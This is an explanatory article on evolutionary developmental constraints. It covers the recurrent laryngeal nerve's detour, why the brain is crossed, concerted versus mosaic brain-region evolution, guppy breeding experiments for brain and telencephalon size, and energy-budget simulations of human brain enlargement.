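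*Increased prediction of right nonrecurrent laryngeal nerve in thyroid surgery* explains that the two sides differ because different arteries survive. On the left, the sixth artery persists as a link between the lung artery and the aorta, and it holds the nerve down. On the right, the outer part of the sixth artery disappears, so the nerve slides up to the fourth artery, which becomes the first part of the subclavian artery.

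All four-limbed vertebrates have the loop. The palaeontologist Wedel (2016), in *Path of the recurrent laryngeal nerve in frogs, giraffes, and elasmosaurs*, points out that even frogs do, although they have so little neck that the detour is trivial. The loop was probably almost no disadvantage to the first four-limbed animals. Later, each small increase in neck length brought whatever advantage a longer neck gives, but also made the nerve slightly longer.

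In a large giraffe, the nerve fibres from the brain to the larynx are close to 5 metres long, according to the McGill Office for Science and Society's *The “Unintelligent Design” of the Recurrent Laryngeal Nerve*. In 2012 Wedel inferred a length of at least 28 metres for the dinosaur *Supersaurus*. He estimated that its neck was at least 14 metres long, based on a single vertebra and the complete neck of a related species, and doubled this because the nerve runs down the neck and back. No fossil preserves the nerve, so the inference depends on the presence of this loop in every living group of four-limbed vertebrates.

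*TREADING CAREFULLY* reports that signals travelled at 50.4 metres per second in a giraffe leg nerve when it was stimulated. At 50 metres per second, a signal in the recurrent laryngeal nerve would take 0.1 seconds to travel 5 metres to a giraffe's larynx and 0.56 seconds to travel 28 metres to that of *Supersaurus*. A direct nerve in a giraffe would be less than a metre long, so the signal would take under 0.02 seconds.

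### People with a direct nerve

In a few people, the right nerve runs directly to the larynx. *The Non-Recurrent Laryngeal Nerve* (Henry, Sanna and colleagues, 2017) combined 53 studies of 33,571 right nerves and estimated that 0.7 percent were direct. The figure was 1.4 percent in dissected bodies, where the nerve is easier to see than during an operation, but this sample was much smaller. *Surgical anatomy of the recurrent laryngeal nerve* (Properzi, Yagnik and colleagues, 2026) counted 39 direct nerves on 4,974 right sides, or 0.78 percent.

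Henry and colleagues found that in nearly nine out of ten of these cases, the person also had an abnormal subclavian artery. The fourth artery on the right had disappeared in the embryo, and the arm received its blood from a vessel that branches off further along the aorta and usually passes behind the gullet. With no artery to pull it down, the nerve stayed in the neck. *Intraoperative Recurrent Laryngeal Nerve Monitoring During Pediatric Cardiac and Thoracic Surgery* notes, however, that the nerve occasionally loops around the abnormal artery instead. Some reports of direct nerves in people with normal arteries may be mistakes, since surgeons can mistake other small nerves nearby for them.

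Direct nerves on the left are far rarer. Henry and colleagues found two among 20,006, both in people whose internal organs were mirror-reversed. *Left Nonrecurrent Laryngeal Nerve* found only six reports in the medical literature, and some anatomists do not count the mirror-image cases, in which the aorta is on the right and the right nerve loops around it. Nobody is known to have had direct nerves on both sides. Losing the sixth artery would not give the left nerve a direct path, because the nerve would presumably slide up to the fourth artery, as the right nerve does, and on the left the fourth artery is part of the aorta.

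Development can therefore produce a working direct route on the right, and Henry and colleagues describe the variant as symptomless. But it usually comes with a rerouted artery, and according to *A non-recurrent inferior laryngeal nerve in a man undergoing thyroidectomy*, nearly 5 percent of people with this artery have difficulty swallowing or other symptoms. *Aberrant Right Subclavian Artery With a Bicarotid Trunk* reports that 25 to 37 percent of patients with the artery have heart defects or chromosomal abnormalities, though doctors probably find it more often in people they are already examining for such problems.

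If people inherited the direct right nerve in a simple way and it raised their fitness by 1 percent, it would spread from 0.7 percent of the population to 99 percent in about 950 generations, or roughly 24,000 years. The variant remains rare, so either people do not inherit it so simply, or it brings no such advantage once the effects of the artery are included.

The evidence for a developmental constraint is stronger on the left, because surveys of 20,000 nerves found no direct one in anyone with normally placed organs. But surveys of patients and dissected bodies cannot show whether embryos with a direct left nerve never form or form but die, a distinction that Cao and colleagues drew.

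### The windpipe and the gullet

The recurrent laryngeal nerve also serves organs other than the larynx, and some critics of the evolutionary explanation, including creationists, raise this as an objection. SV-POW's *The pararecurrent nerve in dogs, and sometimes people too* (2020) describes a dissection in which the nerve sends large branches to the gullet and windpipe on its way up. These organs run down the neck, so some fibres have to go there.

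This doesn't explain why the fibres for the larynx take the same route. *The recurrent laryngeal nerve as evidence for evolution* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019) argues that a separate branch could run straight to the larynx. The vagus already has such a branch, the superior laryngeal nerve, which controls muscles involved in swallowing. Fibres for the gullet can also travel separately. Dogs and some people have an additional "pararecurrent" nerve, and in one human body a variant nerve looped around the aorta alongside the normal one and joined the nerves of the gullet.

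People whose right nerve runs directly to the larynx provide another test of whether the windpipe and gullet need the loop. Most of them have no trouble breathing or swallowing, and for those who do have trouble swallowing, the artery behind the gullet is a sufficient explanation. The test is incomplete because their left nerve still loops and may compensate for the missing loop on the right. The extra branches do not make the detour necessary, but they could make the nerve harder to reroute, since a mutation that moved the whole nerve might leave other organs without a nerve supply.

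### What the detour costs

In humans, 24 centimetres of extra nerve delays a signal by about 5 milliseconds. The brain can compensate for a predictable delay by sending the signal earlier. In a small sample of humans and giraffes, the left nerve also contained more large, fast fibres than the shorter right one, a difference that may have evolved to help signals reach both sides of the larynx together.

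Horses do not seem to have this remedy. *Asymmetric recurrent laryngeal nerve conduction velocities and dorsal cricoarytenoid muscle electromyographic characteristics* reports that in healthy horses, signals in the part of the nerve nearest the larynx travelled at 41 metres per second on the left and 53 on the right. A signal from the upper neck took about 33 milliseconds to arrive on the left, roughly 50% longer than on the right.

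The delay in giraffes is long enough to matter, but their legs have similar delays. A giraffe takes at least 100 milliseconds to respond to something underfoot, about half the time each foot spends on the ground in a gallop. *Sensorimotor responsiveness and resolution* found that giraffes have no special adaptation to speed up the signals in their long legs. Giraffes evidently survive delays of this size, though a late response may be more dangerous when food enters the windpipe than when a foot lands on a stone.

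The clearest harm is recurrent laryngeal neuropathy, a disease of tall horses. The nerve contains their longest motor fibres, up to 2.5 metres, and in this disease the fibres degenerate, mainly on the left side, where the nerve is longer. This weakens the muscles that open the airway, so affected horses breathe noisily and the worst affected cannot exercise hard. *Recognising the potential of large animals for modelling neuromuscular junction physiology* cites evidence that most horses of large breeds, and perhaps all, have the disease to some degree.

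Genetic evidence also connects the disease with size. In *Genomic analysis establishes correlation between growth and laryngeal neuropathy in Thoroughbreds* (2014), Boyko, Brooks and colleagues identified a region of the genome that accounted for 6 percent of the variation in the disease, according to *PLAG1 and NCAPG‐LCORL in livestock*. The variant that makes horses taller also raises their risk. But length is probably not the only cause. In *A genome‐wide association study for recurrent laryngeal neuropathy in the Thoroughbred horse* (2025), McGivney, McGivney and colleagues looked for risk variants that do not act through height and identified a candidate gene that regulates the structure of myelin. People have also bred these horses for size and speed, so the disease shows how the detour can harm an animal under unusual selection, but it is much weaker evidence of harm in the wild.

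If the detour in the human nerve does too little harm for selection to outweigh chance, it would persist whether or not evolution had a path to a shorter nerve. That would make it weaker evidence of a serious constraint. Giraffes are better evidence because they would benefit more from a shorter nerve. *Supersaurus* would be better still, but Wedel inferred the course of its nerve by assuming that the loop could not easily disappear, so using it as evidence for that assumption would be circular.

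### Why the brain is crossed

Embryonic history may also explain why each half of the human brain mostly controls, and receives sensation from, the opposite side of the body. The main pathway for voluntary movement, the corticospinal tract, starts in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Between 75 and 90 percent of its fibres cross over just before they reach the spinal cord. Fibres from the eyes cross at the optic chiasm, under the brain. Smell and taste don't cross, and each half of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, coordinates movement on its own side of the body. According to *Opposite asymmetries of face and trunk and of kissing and hugging*, all known vertebrates have a crossed forebrain and no invertebrate does.

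Ramón y Cajal proposed in 1898 that the crossing of nerve fibres began with vision. The lens reverses the image in each eye, so in an animal with eyes at the sides of its head, the two images would join in the wrong order if each stayed on its own side. Crossing the fibres makes the scene continuous. He thought the pathways for touch and movement then crossed to match. Roze, Dubacq and Welniarz (2025), in *Corticospinal Tract Development, Evolution, and Skilled Movements*, still think this is the likely advantage of crossing. A threat on the left activates the right half of the brain, which moves the left limbs and sends the animal to the right, away from the threat.

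*An Ancestral Axial Twist Explains the Contralateral Forebrain and the Optic Chiasm* (de Lussanet and Osse, 2010) describes several problems with this theory. Vertebrates move their eyes, so the two images cannot stay aligned. In vertebrates other than mammals, only a fairly small bundle of fibres joins the two halves of the cortex, which is surprising if the halves have to form one picture. Squid, octopuses and insects also see and move well without a systematically crossed brain.

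De Lussanet and Osse propose that an ancestor of vertebrates came to lie on its left side. To restore its symmetry, the front of the head turned a further 90 degrees in the same direction while the rest of the body turned 90 degrees back. This reversed the forebrain and eyes relative to everything behind them, so the nerve fibres had to cross to reach their old targets. The smell pathways did not cross, because the nose and forebrain turned together. De Lussanet and Osse report tissue movements of the predicted kind in zebrafish and chick embryos, but they concede that the evolutionary part of their explanation is speculative.

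Wessendorf and Wang (2026), in *Why is the right side of the brain responsible for the left*, object that a twist in the first vertebrates cannot explain most of the crossed pathways, because those pathways did not yet exist. They compared living vertebrates to work out the order in which the crossings appeared. Vision came first, in a midbrain region called the optic tectum, which holds a map of the animal's surroundings. Maps for touch and hearing, and the pathways for movement, later lined up with the visual map. When mammals evolved their cortex, most of the systems it had to connect with were already crossed. An uncrossed cortex would have needed either extra crossings or a complete rewiring.

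The order of events is the best-supported part of this account. It does not explain why vision originally crossed, though a twist might. Wessendorf and Wang's claim that a crossed brain needs less wiring than an uncrossed one is still a prediction, because nobody has compared the two designs.

Exceptions show how firmly the crossing is fixed. In hedgehogs and moles the corticospinal tract is mostly uncrossed, although their ancestors probably had a crossed one, so evolution can reverse at least this part. People with two defective copies of the gene ROBO3 lack the major crossings in the brainstem. *Ipsilateral hemiparesis caused by putaminal hemorrhage in a patient* describes one such person, whose brain haemorrhage weakened the side of the body on which it occurred. People with this condition cannot move their eyes from side to side and develop a curved spine. *Mutation in ROBO3 Gene in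 Patients with Horizontal Gaze Palsy* reports that they seem to have few other difficulties, but standardised psychological tests are lacking.

A partly crossed tract can make the hands harder to control. In people with one defective copy of the gene DCC, each half of the brain sends strong signals to both sides of the spinal cord. When they move one hand, the other copies it. Roze and colleagues note that people with such mirror movements cannot use their hands independently. For an animal that depends on its hands, the route from a crossed to an uncrossed tract may therefore pass through a fitness valley. Goats and elephants have tracts that supply both sides, so the valley may be shallow or absent for animals without hands.

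There is also no evidence that an uncrossed brain would work better. The crossing may be like the rule about which side of the road to drive on, where either side works as long as everyone uses the same one. If so, history determined the brain's layout without making it any worse.

### What a nerve in the neck can show about the brain

The recurrent laryngeal nerve shows that development can preserve an arrangement for more than 300 million years after the reason for it has gone, and that a growing body may stretch an old connection instead of replacing it. The brain develops from the same embryo, so it may well contain similar leftovers. But this example cannot show how common they are, because anatomists chose it for its unusual route down into the chest and back up to the throat.

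The recurrent laryngeal nerve is much easier to judge than a brain circuit. It connects two fixed points, so a shorter route is better if all else is equal. In the brain, the positions of the regions can change too, and shortening one connection may lengthen many others. Wasted length is probably also more harmful there, because fibres compete with cells for space inside the skull. Selection against detours should therefore be stronger in the brain than in the neck.

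## Comparative studies and breeding experiments on brain regions

A giraffe's neck could not lengthen without stretching the laryngeal nerve, because the embryo loops that nerve around an artery. Brain regions may be linked in a similar way, so that selection cannot enlarge one without enlarging others that the animal may not need. Biologists call it concerted evolution when brain regions change size together and mosaic evolution when they change separately.

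### Regions that grow together

The case for concerted evolution comes mainly from Finlay and Darlington's *Linked regularities in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* (1995), which analysed the brains of 131 species of primates, bats and insectivores (such as shrews and hedgehogs). The size of the whole brain closely predicted the sizes of its regions, from the medulla at the base to the forebrain. Finlay and Darlington concluded that selection for almost any ability would probably enlarge the whole brain, apart from the regions for smell.

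The regions grow at different rates. The cortex, for example, takes up a larger share of large brains than of small ones. Finlay and Darlington attribute this to when neurons form. Neurons come from dividing precursor cells, and brain regions finish producing neurons in a very similar order across mammals. Charvet (2017) notes that the cortex and cerebellum produce neurons for longer than the medulla or the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. The difference is clearest in animals that develop slowly, such as primates.

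Suppose precursor cells double in number with each round of division, and that they divide 10 times in an early region and 20 times in a late one. A mutation that makes the whole schedule 20 percent longer adds two rounds in the early region and four in the late one, so the early region ends up with 4 times as many cells and the late one with 16 times as many. Real precursors do not all keep doubling, but the example shows how one change in timing could enlarge every region and the late ones most, a rule biologists call "late equals large".

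Finlay, Darlington and Nicastro (2001), in *Developmental structure in brain evolution*, re-examined the 131 species. For 9 of 11 brain structures, variation shared with the other structures mattered more than the animal's body size or the group it belonged to. They accepted that selection sometimes acts on a particular region, but considered this a minor factor. They suggested that a large cortex might have begun as a by-product of a larger brain and become useful later.

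In a comment on that paper, Stout analysed evolutionary changes in region size and found that two factors accounted for about 93 percent of the variation. One involved every structure except the olfactory bulb, which processes smell. The other contrasted the olfactory bulb and the limbic structures, which are involved in emotion and memory, with the visual system.

Brain regions can change independently of overall brain size more than a figure like 93 percent suggests. Suppose brain volumes are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over a 10,000-fold range, and a region's volume is on average proportional to the brain's. If brain size explains 93 percent of the variation in the region's volume, the region will still be more than twice or less than half its predicted size in about a third of species. Such differences could matter a great deal to an animal.

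### Regions that change separately

In 2000 the anthropologist Robert Barton and the biologist Paul Harvey used data on primates and insectivores to argue for mosaic evolution. They found that the neocortex, which makes up most of the mammalian cortex, is about five times as large in primates as in insectivores after allowing for the size of the rest of the brain. Strongly connected regions also tended to change size together, independently of other regions.

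Barton and Harvey's finding about connected regions suggests another reason regions might grow together. A larger cortex may be of little use if the regions that exchange signals with it stay small, so selection may enlarge them all, even if different genes control their growth. Montgomery, Mundy and Barton, in *Brain evolution and development*, call this a functional constraint and think it explains more of the pattern than development does.

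Neuron counts also cast doubt on the idea that brain regions that form late become large. If the cortex is large because its precursors divide for longer, it should have a larger share of the brain's neurons as well as of its volume. But the ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons in the cerebellum is fairly constant across mammals, although the ratio of their volumes varies greatly. Magielse, Heuer and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*, report that the cerebellum gains about four neurons for each one the cortex gains. The human cerebellum has about 80 percent of the brain's neurons in about 10 percent of its volume. Because both regions form late, a shared schedule might explain the steady ratio of neurons, but not why the cortex takes up so much more space in large brains.

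Electric fishes provide some of the best evidence of mosaic evolution. Several groups of fish have separately evolved weak electric discharges, which many use to sense their surroundings. *Convergent mosaic brain evolution is associated with the evolution of novel electrosensory systems* (Schumacher and colleagues, 2022) compared the volumes of seven brain regions in 32 species, including fish from three electric groups: African mormyroids, South American gymnotiforms and *Synodontis* catfishes. The researchers scanned many of the brains with X-rays and combined the results with published measurements.

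Total brain size accounted for about 92 percent of the variation in region volumes. Yet in all three electric groups, the cerebellum and the torus semicircularis, a midbrain region that processes electrical signals, were larger relative to brain size than in non-electric fishes. The torus was most enlarged in mormyroids and gymnotiforms, which have an additional type of electrical sensor and also had a larger hindbrain. Fish that could detect electric fields but not produce them had brains much like those of fish with neither ability.

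The same regions grew in three separate groups, so a single accident in a shared ancestor cannot explain the growth. Three origins are still a small sample, and the comparison cannot show whether the cerebellum grew before or after the fish began producing electricity. But even if total brain size explains most of the variation in the size of regions, the result shows that regions can depart from this pattern when an animal takes up a new way of life.

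The two sides disagree less than the names of their theories suggest. In a reply to critics, Finlay and colleagues said they were claiming that developmental constraint had an unexpectedly large role, not an exclusive one.

### What comparisons between species cannot show

*Understanding the Evolution of Mammalian Brain Structures* notes that the two theories are based on the same mammalian data. A simulation in *An agent-based model clarifies the importance of functional and developmental integration* (Avin, Currie and Montgomery, 2021) shows why researchers cannot use those data to decide between the theories.

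The simulated animals had brains made of several components, each with a size that could mutate. Avin and colleagues separately varied developmental coupling (how far a mutation changed all the components together) and functional dependence (how far the benefit of one component depended on the sizes of the others). They ran each combination 1,000 times, with 100 animals evolving for 100 generations.

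As expected, components with strong developmental coupling grew and shrank together. But strong functional dependence kept component sizes fairly similar even without any developmental coupling. A biologist who saw only the final brains could not tell which cause was responsible. The model uses no data from real animals, but none is needed to show that the same pattern can have two causes.

A third possible cause is that similar selection pressures act on each region. *Mosaic and Concerted Brain Evolution*, a commentary, suggests that this may be the main reason regions scale together. An animal that moves into a more demanding environment might benefit from better sight, memory and control of movement, even if none of these depended on the others.

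Measuring brains as they grow does not separate the causes either. In *Exploring Larval Axolotl Brain Development*, Houle, Larouche and Cloutier (2026) measured the brains of 77 axolotl larvae at four stages. Region volumes generally increased with total brain volume, but the olfactory bulbs and the optic tectum, a visual region, grew faster than the rest soon after hatching. Houle and colleagues think both kinds of constraint may be involved. However, all the larvae had the same two parents, so the data are much more useful for studying how an axolotl's brain grows than for finding which inherited differences selection could use.

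Genetic studies provide more direct evidence. If the same genes control the size of every region, animals that inherit a large cerebellum should usually inherit a large forebrain too. Montgomery and colleagues review studies of mice, sticklebacks, chickens and primates that found substantial genetic independence between regions. Avin and colleagues caution that such studies measure only the variation in today's populations. The mutations that change brains over millions of years might be rarer and have broader effects.

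### Breeding guppies for larger brains

A breeding experiment can show directly whether selection on one trait also changes others. Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and their colleagues in Sweden have tested this in guppies, small fish that breed quickly. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes the procedure. The researchers had to kill a guppy to weigh its brain, so they first let each pair produce at least two broods. They compared the parents' brain weights with the weights expected for fish of their length.

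They began with three separate populations of 75 pairs each. From each, they bred one line from the offspring of the pairs with the largest brains for their body length and another from the offspring of those with the smallest. Repeating the selection in three populations makes it less likely that a difference between the lines arose by chance in one small group of fish.

*Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* reports that the lines differed in relative brain size by 9 percent after two generations. *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size in visual acuity* reports a difference of 13.6 percent after four. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test* reports a difference of 15.4 percent after five, along with an 11.9 percent difference in the number of neurons. The difference in brain size after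 five generations averages about 3 percent per generation, but the lines were moving in opposite directions, so each changed by only about 1.5 percent per generation if both changed equally fast.

Large-brained females did better in a learning task. The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe disputed that this showed better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended that interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). In *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning task* (2014), Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues found that large-brained males were faster to learn the way through a maze to a female. But brain size did not predict which strategy females used when researchers repeatedly switched the rewarded choice.

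The large-brained guppy lines also had fewer offspring, weaker innate immunity and shorter natural lifespans. Kotrschal (2015) found that large-brained females grew more slowly during their first 10 weeks. These drawbacks suggest that a trade-off, rather than a lack of variation, keeps guppies from evolving larger brains in the wild. The trade-off may differ in other animals. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello told National Geographic, in *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, that she was wary of extending the result beyond guppies and would like to see similar work in mammals such as mice.

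### Breeding for one region

The more direct test of concerted evolution is to select for the size of a single region. Fong, Rogell and colleagues (2021) selected guppies for the relative size of the telencephalon in *Rapid mosaic brain evolution under artificial selection for relative telencephalon size in the guppy*. The telencephalon is the front part of the brain, which fish use for learning and memory. In mammals it includes the cortex.

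They again started with three populations of 75 pairs and killed the parents after breeding. They photographed each brain from four sides and estimated the volumes of six regions from their length, width and height. Then they ranked the pairs by the size of the telencephalon relative to the rest of the brain. The offspring of the top 15 pairs founded one line, those of the bottom 15 founded another, and those of 15 random pairs founded a control line. They repeated the selection in each generation with 30 pairs per line.

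After four generations, guppies in the upward-selected lines had a telencephalon about 10 percent larger than those in the downward-selected lines, a difference of roughly 2.5 percent per generation. Fong and colleagues found no significant difference in the other five brain regions. This is good evidence that guppies have inherited variation that affects the telencephalon more than the rest of the brain. Strict concerted evolution would rule out such variation.

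It is weaker evidence that the other regions stayed the same. In females, the uncertainty range for the optic tectum excludes a change of more than about 5 percent in either direction, but the range for the cerebellum allows a change of up to about 13 percent, as large as the change in the telencephalon. *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals* (Boussard, Ahlkvist and colleagues, 2025) also reports that later work found smaller optic tecta in males from the fifth generation.

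The change in each direction is also uncertain, because neither the upward nor the downward lines differed significantly from the controls, although the difference for upward-selected females was close to significant. Most of the selected fish were also within the range that Fong and colleagues found in 16 wild populations, so the experiment mainly moved the average within existing variation.

Fong and colleagues found no difference in first-brood size, and suggest that enlarging one useful region may take fewer resources than enlarging the whole brain. This is plausible, but their estimate is compatible with anything from about 19 percent fewer offspring to 80 percent more in the lines bred for a larger region. The fish also had regular food and no predators, which may have hidden a disadvantage. Later work on these lines found no reduction in gut size either.

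The larger telencephalon seems to be useful. Triki, Fong and colleagues found that the lines differed in executive functions, the mental processes that control goal-directed behaviour. Boussard and colleagues tested how groups respond to danger. They released 121 shoals of eight fish into a Y-shaped maze with a model predator, a fishing lure painted to look like a pike cichlid, in one arm. They timed how long five of the eight fish took to enter the other arm.

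Shoals with larger telencephala took 50 seconds on average, compared with 75 for the others, but were not significantly more accurate. In both lines, most fish chose the safe arm first. The lines did not differ in how closely the fish swam together or how well they aligned with their neighbours.

Boussard and colleagues think the fish with larger telencephala processed information faster. These fish also swam faster during the test, which could be a cause or a result of their quicker decisions. Boussard and colleagues favour the second explanation because the same shoals had not differed in swimming speed in an open arena. However, the 121 shoals came from only three pairs of lines, so they are not independent tests of the effect of selection. Inherited differences unrelated to the telencephalon could also have built up in lines this small. The lure did not attack, so the experiment does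 not show that quicker shoals would survive more often.

### Evolvability

A lineage's evolvability is its capacity to produce inherited variation that selection can use. Development can reduce evolvability for some changes and increase it for others. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution* calls the word "constraint" a bit misleading because development also channels the variation that selection works on.

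Suppose an animal would benefit from a brain twice as large with the same proportions. If each of 10 regions had its own growth control, selection would have to change all 10, and each change might upset the balance with the others. If one gene controlled how long cells kept dividing in every region, a single mutation could enlarge them all. But that mutation would be a poor way to enlarge only the region for smell.

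Selection in the guppies may have acted on such a general control. The brain-size lines differed in the activity of a gene called Angiopoietin-1, which Montgomery and colleagues say affects how many neurons the precursor cells produce. Development also has local controls. In the ancestors of parrots and songbirds, neurons formed later in the telencephalon, which gave precursors there more time to multiply and made the region larger. In *Astyanax* cavefish, a signalling protein is active over a different area of the embryo's brain, which changes the size of the hypothalamus in particular. These are examples of the modular pleiotropy described earlier.

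Avin and colleagues used their simulation to find out when a general control is better than local ones, by having animals with full, partial and no developmental coupling compete. When the average benefit of brain tissue was 1.5 times its cost, uncoupled animals usually won if the components worked independently, while strong dependence between components usually favored fully coupled animals. Partly coupled animals very rarely won. Full coupling did better when the benefit was twice the cost, probably because growing the whole brain was worthwhile even if some of the growth was unnecessary. Coupling could also help when the cost exceeded the benefit, by letting the whole brain shrink quickly.

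A shared growth programme may therefore persist because it is useful, not because evolution cannot change it. Many supporters of concerted evolution now take this view, according to Avin and colleagues.

After four generations of selection in separate experiments, guppy lines differed by about 10 percent in telencephalon size and 13.6 percent in whole-brain size. There is little sign here that changing the size of one region is much harder than changing the size of the whole brain, as Fisher's geometric model suggested it might be. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments used different measurements and selected different proportions of the fish, and the telencephalon may vary more to begin with.

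These experiments tested only changes in size. Selection made a region that every guppy already has, the telencephalon, somewhat larger or smaller, and Fong and colleagues did not measure whether its connections changed. A few generations of breeding mostly rearrange gene variants that the fish already have, because useful new mutations are rare in such small populations. To test whether selection could produce a new circuit plan, such as a retina with its layers reversed, breeders would need animals that already varied in that direction, or enough animals and time for the necessary mutations to occur.

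## Simulations of human brain enlargement

Nobody can rerun the evolution of the human brain the way breeders can select guppies for larger brains. About four million years ago, our relatives the australopithecines had brains slightly larger than a chimpanzee's, and brain size in the human lineage has roughly tripled since then. Biologists have proposed that larger brains helped our ancestors find food, deal with one another or learn from one another.

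Researchers usually test such ideas by looking for correlations. For example, *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo* (Will, Krapp and colleagues, 2021) compared fossils with reconstructions of past climates. But correlations are hard to interpret. If large-brained species live in large groups, group life may have favoured larger brains, or larger brains may have made group life possible. The causes may also differ between species, and the human enlargement happened only once. In *Sizing up human brain evolution*, the anthropologist McElreath (2018) compares the problem to understanding racing cars. Correlating engine size with the mass and shape of cars would reveal little about their design, whereas a model based on physical laws could predict which combinations work.

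González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, recommend simulating human brain enlargement under different assumptions, comparing each simulation with fossils and growth records, and keeping the model that fits best. Climate scientists, who have only one Earth to study, used this approach to show that people are warming the planet.

### An energy budget for a growing body

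The biologist Mauricio González-Forero and his colleagues have been developing such a model since 2017. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) describes a version that follows females from birth to age 47. Each female has a brain, reproductive tissue and other body tissue. Her energy supply depends on her body size and on how well she obtains food. She uses some of this energy to maintain her tissues and the rest to grow them. A kilogram of brain needs 313 megajoules a year for maintenance, about ten times as much as a kilogram of other body tissue.

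For every tenth of a year of life, three inherited settings control how a simulated female divides her growth energy among the three tissues. There are 1,410 settings in all, and mutations change them slightly.

About half of the brain's energy goes into learning and remembering skills. A brain of 1.3 kilograms needs about 407 megajoules a year for maintenance. The model assumes that maintaining each terabyte of skill takes 50 megajoules a year, so half of the brain's energy can maintain about 4 terabytes. More skill brings in more energy, so the energy a female puts into her brain in childhood benefits her later.

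The simulated female uses her skills to get food alone, with a partner, against another individual, or with a partner against another pair. The modeller chooses how often she faces each kind of challenge and how quickly the benefit of additional skill declines. The benefit might decline slowly in a species with culture, because even a skilled individual could learn useful things from others.

In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, González-Forero and Gardner (2018) found that modern human brains and bodies were best reproduced by a mixture of challenges: 60 percent getting food alone, 30 percent cooperation and 10 percent competition between pairs. More cooperation led to smaller brains, because individuals could rely on their partners' skills. Competition could start an arms race, but clever rivals made food so hard to win that growing a brain stopped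 being worthwhile. Females then did better by reproducing early, and brain size collapsed.

### Path peaks

The 2018 version could calculate only where evolution would end. To simulate the path there, González-Forero added a general theory of development from *How development affects evolution* (2023). According to this theory, evolution usually stops before reaching a peak of the landscape because development links traits.

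Take an organ of size x and an inherited growth setting y, measured from some baseline. Suppose that

fitness = 1 − [(x − 3)² + y²]/10

This landscape has a single peak, where organ size x is 3, the growth setting y is 0 and fitness is 1. But x and y cannot vary separately, because development turns each growth setting into a particular size. If the rule is x = 1 + y, a setting of 0 produces an organ of size 1, so no organism can be at the peak. All possible organisms lie along a straight path through the landscape. A population climbs this path until it reaches the path peak, the highest point on the path, where x = 2, y = 1 and fitness is 0.8.

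At the path peak, a larger organ would still raise fitness, and so would a lower growth setting. But any mutation that enlarges the organ raises the setting by the same amount, so the benefit and harm cancel out. The standard equations for the evolution of several traits usually assume some inherited variation in every direction. Under that assumption, correlations between traits change the population's route, but the population eventually reaches the peak of the landscape.

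Now suppose the landscape stays the same but the rule of development changes to the curved path x = 1 + y + 3y²/2. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles use both this path and the straight one as illustrations. Although the landscape has only one peak, fitness along the curved path has two. The higher peak, with a fitness of 0.93, is at about x = 2.76 and y = 0.80, and the lower, with a fitness of 0.78, is at about x = 2.56 and y = −1.41. Between them fitness falls to 0.52, so a population that starts with y below about −0.39 climbs to the lower peak and gets stuck there.

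This is compatible with Wright's picture. His landscape assigns a fitness to each genotype, and in this example the genotype is y. A graph of fitness against y for the curved path would show two ordinary local peaks with a valley between them. The theory adds a way to separate how development shapes that graph from how the usefulness of the traits does.

The brain model has at least two path peaks under the conditions that best fit modern humans. When González-Forero started from a genotype that produced large enough bodies, human-sized brains evolved. When he started from one that produced small bodies, the brain disappeared, and females reproduced briefly while young and then shrank. If individuals always got food on their own, large brains evolved even from the small-bodied genotype.

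### Matches and mismatches

To simulate six species in the genus *Homo*, González-Forero first evolved a genotype with roughly australopithecine brain and body sizes, then switched to the challenges and learning conditions that best fitted each species. The table shows the average adult sizes that González-Forero and Gardner tried to match, and the simulated histories that González-Forero and Gómez-Robles describe.

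| Species | Observed brain (kg) | Observed body (kg) | Simulated brain size over evolution | Age at full brain size in model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *H. habilis* | 0.60 | 32 | Swings between 0.4 and almost 1.0 kg | 2–3 |
| *H. ergaster* | 0.85 | 56 | Swings between 0.75 and over 1.0 kg | 3–4 |
| *H. erectus* | 0.98 | 55 | Rises quickly from 0.7 to 1.0 kg | 7–8 |
| *H. heidelbergensis* | 1.16 | 54 | Rises too quickly | About 11 |
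| *H. neanderthalensis* | 1.44 | 66 | Rises too quickly | Over 12 |
| *H. sapiens* | 1.31 | 51 | Rises over about 250 steps | Over 12 |

The simulations end very close to the observed sizes of all six species, but this is weak evidence for the model. If the shares of the four challenges vary in steps of 10 percentage points, there are 286 possible mixtures, and the modellers could also choose how quickly the benefit of skill declined. They adjusted these settings to match only two numbers for each species.

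Results that the modellers did not aim for are more informative. During simulated evolution toward *H. sapiens*, brain size roughly doubled whenever body size doubled, much as in the fossils. González-Forero also generated a million random genotypes under the same conditions and let them grow without evolving. About 96 percent failed to produce a viable body. Among the rest, individuals with twice the body size had brains only about 1.45 times as large, similar to the relationship in other primates and mammals. None had a brain and body of human size, so selection was also necessary to produce them.

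The timing fits less well. If each evolutionary step lasts 11,500 years, the brain of *H. sapiens* takes about 2.9 million years to evolve, close to the age of the genus. But the step length is only illustrative, and when González-Forero divided life into intervals half as long, evolution took twice as many steps. At 11,500 years per step, *H. heidelbergensis* reaches its full brain size more than a million years too early. Longer steps would reduce this error but worsen the match for *H. sapiens*.

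The simulations also differ from the fossil record in how brain size changes over time. In several of them, it rises abruptly and then levels off. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, found that brain size increased mainly within species, and faster in more recent species. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also reports an acceleration, after allowing for body size.

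Some of these abrupt changes happen because conditions switch suddenly, which alters how individuals grow before any mutation occurs. In the *H. sapiens* simulation, this effect alone enlarges the brain from australopithecine size to about the size of *H. habilis*. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles think that such a large immediate response is unrealistic and that real conditions probably changed more gradually.

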